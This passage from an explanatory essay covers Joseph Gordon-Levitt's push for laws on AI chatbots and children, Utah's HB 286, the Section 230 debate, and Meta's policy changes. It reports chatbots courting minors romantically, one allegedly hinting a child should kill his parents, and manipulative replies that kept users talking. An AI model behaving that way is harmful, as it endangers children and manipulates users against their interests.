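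The evidence of serious harm to children comes from individual cases. Torney told the Senate that such harm was "already documented". His examples included the suicide of a teenager who had used the companion app Character.AI, and a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot on the app hinted that a child should kill his parents for limiting his screen time. Neither case involved Meta, and neither provides much evidence about the ordinary teenager who chats with a companion a few times a month.

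Gordon-Levitt responds to this uncertainty by comparing chatbots to cigarettes. He told the Sundance audience that children smoked openly a century ago because people did not know what it did to them, and that he was glad the argument over AI had started earlier than the one over social media. The comparison assumes that chatbots will prove similarly harmful, which is the point in dispute. It works better as an argument for caution where restrictions would take away little of value. A 13-year-old loses nothing worthwhile if a chatbot may not declare its love for them, but a lonely 16-year-old might lose something if the law took away every chatbot they could confide in.

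### Why he thinks companies cannot restrain themselves

Gordon-Levitt argues that legislation is needed because of competition as well as greed. In *Your digital self should belong to you* (2025), the transcript of a talk he gave at Web Summit in Lisbon, he says that running HitRecord with venture capital taught him that such companies must put business first, because otherwise a competitor will. He concludes that shaming them is useless, and points to the arena he was speaking in, where the audience could trust the roof because whoever built it had to follow a building code. According to Fortune, he said at its conference that a company taking the "high road" risks being beaten by one on the "low road".

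Meta's own history fits this fairly well, since its chatbot was safer than its rivals' in 2023 and the company responded by loosening the limits. But competition does not always lead companies to loosen limits. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, requires users of its chatbot Claude to be at least 18. It can keep that rule partly because it sells access to its models and does not depend on teenagers' attention. In the farewell experiments, the manipulative replies that kept people talking also made them more inclined to quit the app, which suggests another check on this pressure. Companies might learn from that to behave better, or only to manipulate people less obviously.

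Stephen Messer, an entrepreneur at the Fortune conference, objected that regulation helps China. He said privacy concerns had destroyed the American facial-recognition industry and let China take the lead within six months. Gordon-Levitt answered that opponents of regulation often pick out bad laws to argue against all laws, and he called for a middle ground. A stronger reply would have been that Messer's example involved limits on an entire technology, while a ban on romantic conversation with children would not limit how capable companies could make their models.

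### Whose job is it?

Many people answer Gordon-Levitt by saying that parents should simply not let their children use these products. One Reddit user made this argument in the discussion of his toy video. Gordon-Levitt responded to the objection on 12 December in "Parents Need To Parent". According to the summary in his journal, he thinks parents should do all they can to keep children away from addictive algorithms but cannot carry all of the responsibility.

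At Sundance, Gordon-Levitt said that a parent can refuse to let a child use a service, but the child will reply that everyone else in the class has it. Refusing has social consequences for a family that does it alone, but these would disappear if all families refused together. He called this a coordination problem and said, "that's what laws are for." He applies the same reasoning to companies, none of which wants to be the only one to hold back.

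This works better for social media than for companions. If Pew is right that about one teenager in eight has used a chatbot for emotional support, a child without one is hardly an outcast. But Meta's chatbots are built into its apps, so a parent cannot keep them away from a child just by not installing them. The parental controls Meta announced in October 2025 would let parents switch off the AI characters but not the assistant, according to Fortune (2025).

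Parents also have to know that they have a decision to make. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86 percent used AI, while more than four in ten said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about using it safely. Informing parents better would help and wouldn't require a law, but even an attentive parent cannot see what chatbot behavior a company has told its trainers to accept.

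### What he would allow

Gordon-Levitt has said repeatedly that he is not against AI. He lets one of his sons work on digital music for as long as the boy likes, and distinguishes this from exposing him to algorithms designed to be addictive. In Utah he was hopeful about AI in schools and health care, provided that developers built the school tools for children's well-being. The A.V. Club noted that his Creators Coalition on AI also does not oppose the technology, but wants it used responsibly.

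His language about the companies has become harsher. In September 2026 he said they were operating in a way that "the law should be shutting them down" (Dodds, 2026, *The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down*). A month later he told the Times that people should worry about those building AI, not AI itself. He also said that models were learning to befriend people and make them fall in love (Piwoński, 2026, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt ostrzega przed zagrożeniami związanymi z AI*).

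Yet in Utah he had rejected a total ban even on AI companions. He compared them to alcohol and gambling, and said society should call them "an indulgence and a vice and a trick" instead of a substitute for friendship. Most countries let adults drink and gamble but forbid businesses to sell either to children. Treating companions the same way would require companies to find out how old their users are. For its chatbots, Meta relied mainly on the age listed on the account.

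## The push for laws in 2026 and what Meta changed

Gordon-Levitt had predicted in his video that the first laws on AI would come from the states. On 27 January 2026, he testified in favour of Utah's House Bill 286 while in the state for the Sundance festival. Its sponsor was Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work for Google.

### What Utah's House Bill 286 required

The bill applied to "large frontier developers", which the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) defines as companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million that have trained a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Each would have had to publish a public safety plan for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A company would also have needed a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that minors were likely to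 use and that had at least a million monthly users.

In the child protection plan, the company had to describe how it assessed the risks to minors, what it did to reduce them, and how it used outsiders to check both. It also had to publish a summary of its risk assessments before putting a new model into the chatbot. If the chatbot seriously harmed a child, the company had 15 days to report it to the state.

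Employees could report dangers to a state office, or anonymously within the company. Anyone punished for doing so could sue for their job back and double their lost pay. The state could seek up to $1 million for a company's first violation of the safety rules and up to $3 million for each later one.

Fiefia told the committee that the bill contained "no content mandates" and did not require government approval of AI models. He had already dropped a requirement for an outside audit, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*.

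Gordon-Levitt spoke for about four minutes. He said that making money was the only principle guiding AI companies, and that there were more laws about making and selling a sandwich than about AI (Deseret News, 2026). The committee then approved the bill unanimously. KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt visits Utah to urge regulations on 'amoral' AI companies* suggested that he had swayed the members, but most of the public comments also favoured the bill. He declined to answer reporters' questions about it.

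### Would it have prevented rules like Meta's?

The bill probably would not have directly stopped Meta's chatbots from having romantic conversations with minors, because it did not forbid any particular chatbot answer. It addressed behaviour that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing a minor's death, injury or "severe emotional distress". A child whom a chatbot flatters or courts may not feel distressed, so Meta could have argued that romantic conversation fell outside the definition. The company would have had to publish only a plan describing its general approach, from which it could have removed trade secrets, and could have kept the Content Risk Standards private.

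May Kennedy of the Abundance Institute, a Utah nonprofit that focuses on technology development, also objected to the phrase "severe emotional distress," telling the committee that the bill left AI companies to decide what it meant. The phrase is less vague than she implied, because American courts have long used it in lawsuits over intentional or reckless cruelty. But under the bill, companies would have had to predict such distress rather than judge it after the fact, as courts do. Naming sexual and romantic conversation with minors in the definition would have answered part of her objection and covered Meta's case.

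Andrew Wood of TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, complained that the bill mixed child safety with technical rules for the most powerful models. His criticism was fair, because a small companion app with a modest model can harm a child just as badly, and the bill would not have covered it. Meta easily met the thresholds for revenue and users, but the bill would have covered it only if the company had also trained a large enough model.

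The whistleblower protection might have made more difference. Under a law like this, the Meta employees who had warned about minors and sexual role-play could have taken their warning to the state. A published plan would also have let outsiders compare the chatbots' behaviour with it, and the bill prohibited misleading statements about whether a company was following its plan.

### How the bill failed

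In February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told Utah in a one-page memo that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The memo gave no legal reasons, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Ten parents who said they had lost children to online harms wrote to Utah's leaders in protest, blaming David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. In reply, a White House spokesperson said President Trump wanted a national framework that would protect children, according to Mitchell's *‘Social Media Murdered My Son’* (2026).

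Days after the memo, Utah House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to set the bill aside. The session ended on 6 March without a final vote on it. Fiefia said he would keep working on the bill with the industry.

Fiefia's second bill, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, was closer to the subject of Gordon-Levitt's video. It passed the House 68 to 1, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*, but failed in the Senate 12 to 15, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438*. Utah lawmakers did pass a 4.7 percent tax on profits from targeted advertising that year. But the Utah House of Representatives' *2026* (2026), an October review of the state's child-safety laws, lists no laws on companion chatbots.

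### Section 230

On 4 February Gordon-Levitt went to Washington to support a much broader change, the repeal of Section 230. This 1996 law generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. The Sunset Section 230 Act, from Democratic senator Dick Durbin and Republican senator Lindsey Graham, would repeal it two years after enactment, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*. Gordon-Levitt told senators he wanted the bill to pass "100 to 0". He published the speech in *Senators are people too*.

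A week later, after many people had criticised the speech, he said he wanted to reform Section 230 and keep some of its protections. He saw the repeal bill as a way to force technology companies to negotiate. In *Explaining My Section 230 Speech*, he distinguished free speech, meaning what a person says, from "commercial amplification", in which an algorithm promotes posts to hold attention and sell advertising. He wanted companies to be held responsible for this amplification. He took the distinction from an article by the technologist Jaron Lanier, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang and Allison Stanger.

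He got the history of Section 230 wrong, though, when he said that it treats platforms as neutral carriers, like telephone companies. Techdirt's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Goes To Washington DC, Gets Section 230 Completely Backwards* (2026) pointed out that Congress wrote the law so that platforms could moderate without becoming liable for users' posts. Congress was responding to a ruling that held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post because it moderated its forums.

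Section 230 probably doesn't protect a company from liability for what its own chatbot writes, because the law covers only information that someone else provides and a chatbot composes its own answers. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, takes this view, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). So does the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that defends Section 230. Its *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026) argues that a company has no protection when its AI fabricates harmful content, but does when the AI only repeats what is already online. Many answers mix the user's words with the model's, and EFF wants courts to decide those cases individually.

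Nolan (2025) reported in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* that no court had ruled by October 2025 on whether Section 230 covers AI chatbots. A researcher who had worked on a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide told Nolan that the defendant, Character.AI, had not tried to use Section 230 as a defence. But the lawyer Collin Walke warned that courts tend to extend the law's protection as far as they can, and might treat a chatbot as a neutral tool that merely processes what users type.

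If Cox is right, Meta could already be sued over answers like the one for the eight-year-old, and repealing Section 230 would add little. User-made characters are a harder case, because a user invents the personality and Meta's model writes the lines. In 2023, Josh Hawley proposed a more direct bill that would have excluded generative AI from Section 230, but fellow Republican senator Ted Cruz blocked it. The repeal that Gordon-Levitt supported would mostly affect social media posts.

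Ending Section 230 could also do a lot of damage. Techdirt estimates that a website can get a baseless lawsuit dismissed for $100,000 to $200,000 with Section 230, but would need $5 million or more to win the same case on free-speech grounds. Meta can afford that, but a small competitor can't. Websites might also delete anything that someone threatened to sue over, or stop checking what users post so that nobody could prove they knew about it. In Fight for the Future's open letter *Joseph Gordon-Levitt*, campaigners asked him to withdraw his support. They feared that cautious websites would remove discussions of depression and gender identity that some young people with hostile families depend on.

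Gordon-Levitt accepts part of this. He said that HitRecord could not have paid the legal bills if it had been liable for everything its users posted. He argues that Congress would replace the law before the protection ran out, but that is a lot to expect of a Congress that has struggled to agree on much narrower bills. If Congress failed to do so, small websites would suffer first. Removing the protection only from algorithmic promotion would fit his argument better. Techdirt objects that even this would amount to repeal, since companies would have to fight expensive lawsuits to find out what was still protected.

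The repeal bill was still in committee in early February, according to The National (2026). Senator Dick Durbin renewed his call for it after a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users about safety, according to his office's *Durbin, Hawley, New Mexico Attorney General Demand Action To Protect Children Online*. But that verdict showed that a state could win a case against Meta with Section 230 still in place.

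### Laws in force and bills still pending

By mid-November 2026, Congress had still not passed a law on chatbots and minors. Senators hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026).

The House passed a package of children's online safety measures on 29 June, but the Senate had a competing version, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own bills, which would make AI companies offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots (Birnbaum, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, 2026). The senators also wanted to require technology companies to take "reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors, which the House had left out.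 The two chambers still had no agreement in October, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

In July, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced the federal bill that most directly addresses the conduct covered by Meta's leaked rules. It would prohibit chatbots from having romantic interactions with children or encouraging them to harm themselves, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes another bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, which would set broader federal rules on safety, privacy and parental control.

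Some states already had laws on companion chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires the chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and the company must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar procedure for suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion is not human. Neither law, as enacted, plainly forbids a chatbot from telling a 15-year-old that it loves them.

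Other states were considering their own bills. In September, Pennsylvania's House passed a bill on companion chatbots that a senior Republican called invasive, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026).

### The case against age checks, bans and state laws

On 10 August, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published the most detailed criticism of these proposals, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). The paper accepts that recent suicides and violence have created a need for regulation, but argues that lawmakers are copying policies that already failed for social media.

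Ambrose opposes mandatory age verification because it makes every user, including adults, hand over more personal information. She also opposes banning chatbots for all minors, because that would take away the chatbots' benefits too. She counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and expects a patchwork of laws to make compliance harder without protecting children much better.

Instead, Ambrose wants Congress to require phones and other devices to offer a "child flag". A parent would switch it on once, and the device would tell apps and websites that its user is a child. Services with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content for the child. She also recommends better parental controls and specific rules for conversations about suicide.

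The flag would be cheap and private, but it would not protect a child who borrows an adult's phone or whose parents never switch it on. Lawmakers can also deal with the worst behaviour without a new way to find out a user's age. In the example from Meta's leaked rulebook, the child had already said they were eight. A law could forbid chatbots from having romantic conversations with anyone who the company knows is a minor or who says they are one. This would not require identity checks or take chatbots away from teenagers, but it would not protect a child who lied about their age.

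The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is a good argument for a federal law, but Congress hasn't passed one. The complaint is weaker against a rule this simple, because a company could follow it in every state with little need for different versions of its chatbot.

Ambrose partly approves of the CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill that would let parents set time limits and turn off notifications. EFF opposes it, arguing in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) that Congress would be imposing a single way of raising children.

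### What Meta changed

Meta made its first changes in August 2025, within weeks of the Reuters articles. After deleting the passages, the company said it was training its chatbots not to discuss subjects such as self-harm or romance with teenagers, and to direct the teenagers to expert help instead. It also limited teenagers to a selected group of AI characters "for now". Meta described these steps to Nolan as "an extra precaution". No law required them, but Hawley had already opened his investigation, so the company faced political pressure as well as bad publicity.

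Meta announced the parental controls for AI characters in October 2025, about two weeks after Gordon-Levitt's video and a month after the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and several other companies to explain how they protected minors from companion chatbots. There is no evidence that the video influenced the decision. The video cannot have caused the retraining or the first limits on characters, which came earlier.

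In January 2026 Meta went further and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant. The decision was formally voluntary, but Meta made it days before the New Mexico trial began.

On 16 July, Digital Trends reported that Meta was adding parental alerts and human review for when a teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggested a risk of self-harm (Mangalam, 2026, *Meta AI will bring parents into the loop when teens mention self-harm*). The change addressed the poor crisis responses that Common Sense Media had found almost a year earlier. No court had ordered it, though Meta was facing lawsuits over children's safety.

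The largest concessions came in August 2026, when Meta settled a lawsuit by the attorneys general of 29 states over children's addiction to social media. Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion over ten years, according to *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026). Utah's legislature puts the figure at $12.2 billion, perhaps because the larger sum combines more than one settlement. Meta was acting under legal pressure, since losing in court could have cost it up to $200 billion.

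Under the settlement, minors get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, with further limits at night and during school. The two-hour limit lasts for up to five years. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt similar rules, the daily limit falls to one hour and the term extends to ten years. This clause addresses the competition that Gordon-Levitt blames for companies' behaviour, because Meta accepts the strictest limit only if its rivals restrict minors' use too.

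The reported terms concern social media and do not mention chatbots. But Meta must get better at verifying users' ages, which could make its chatbots' protections for teenagers more reliable too.
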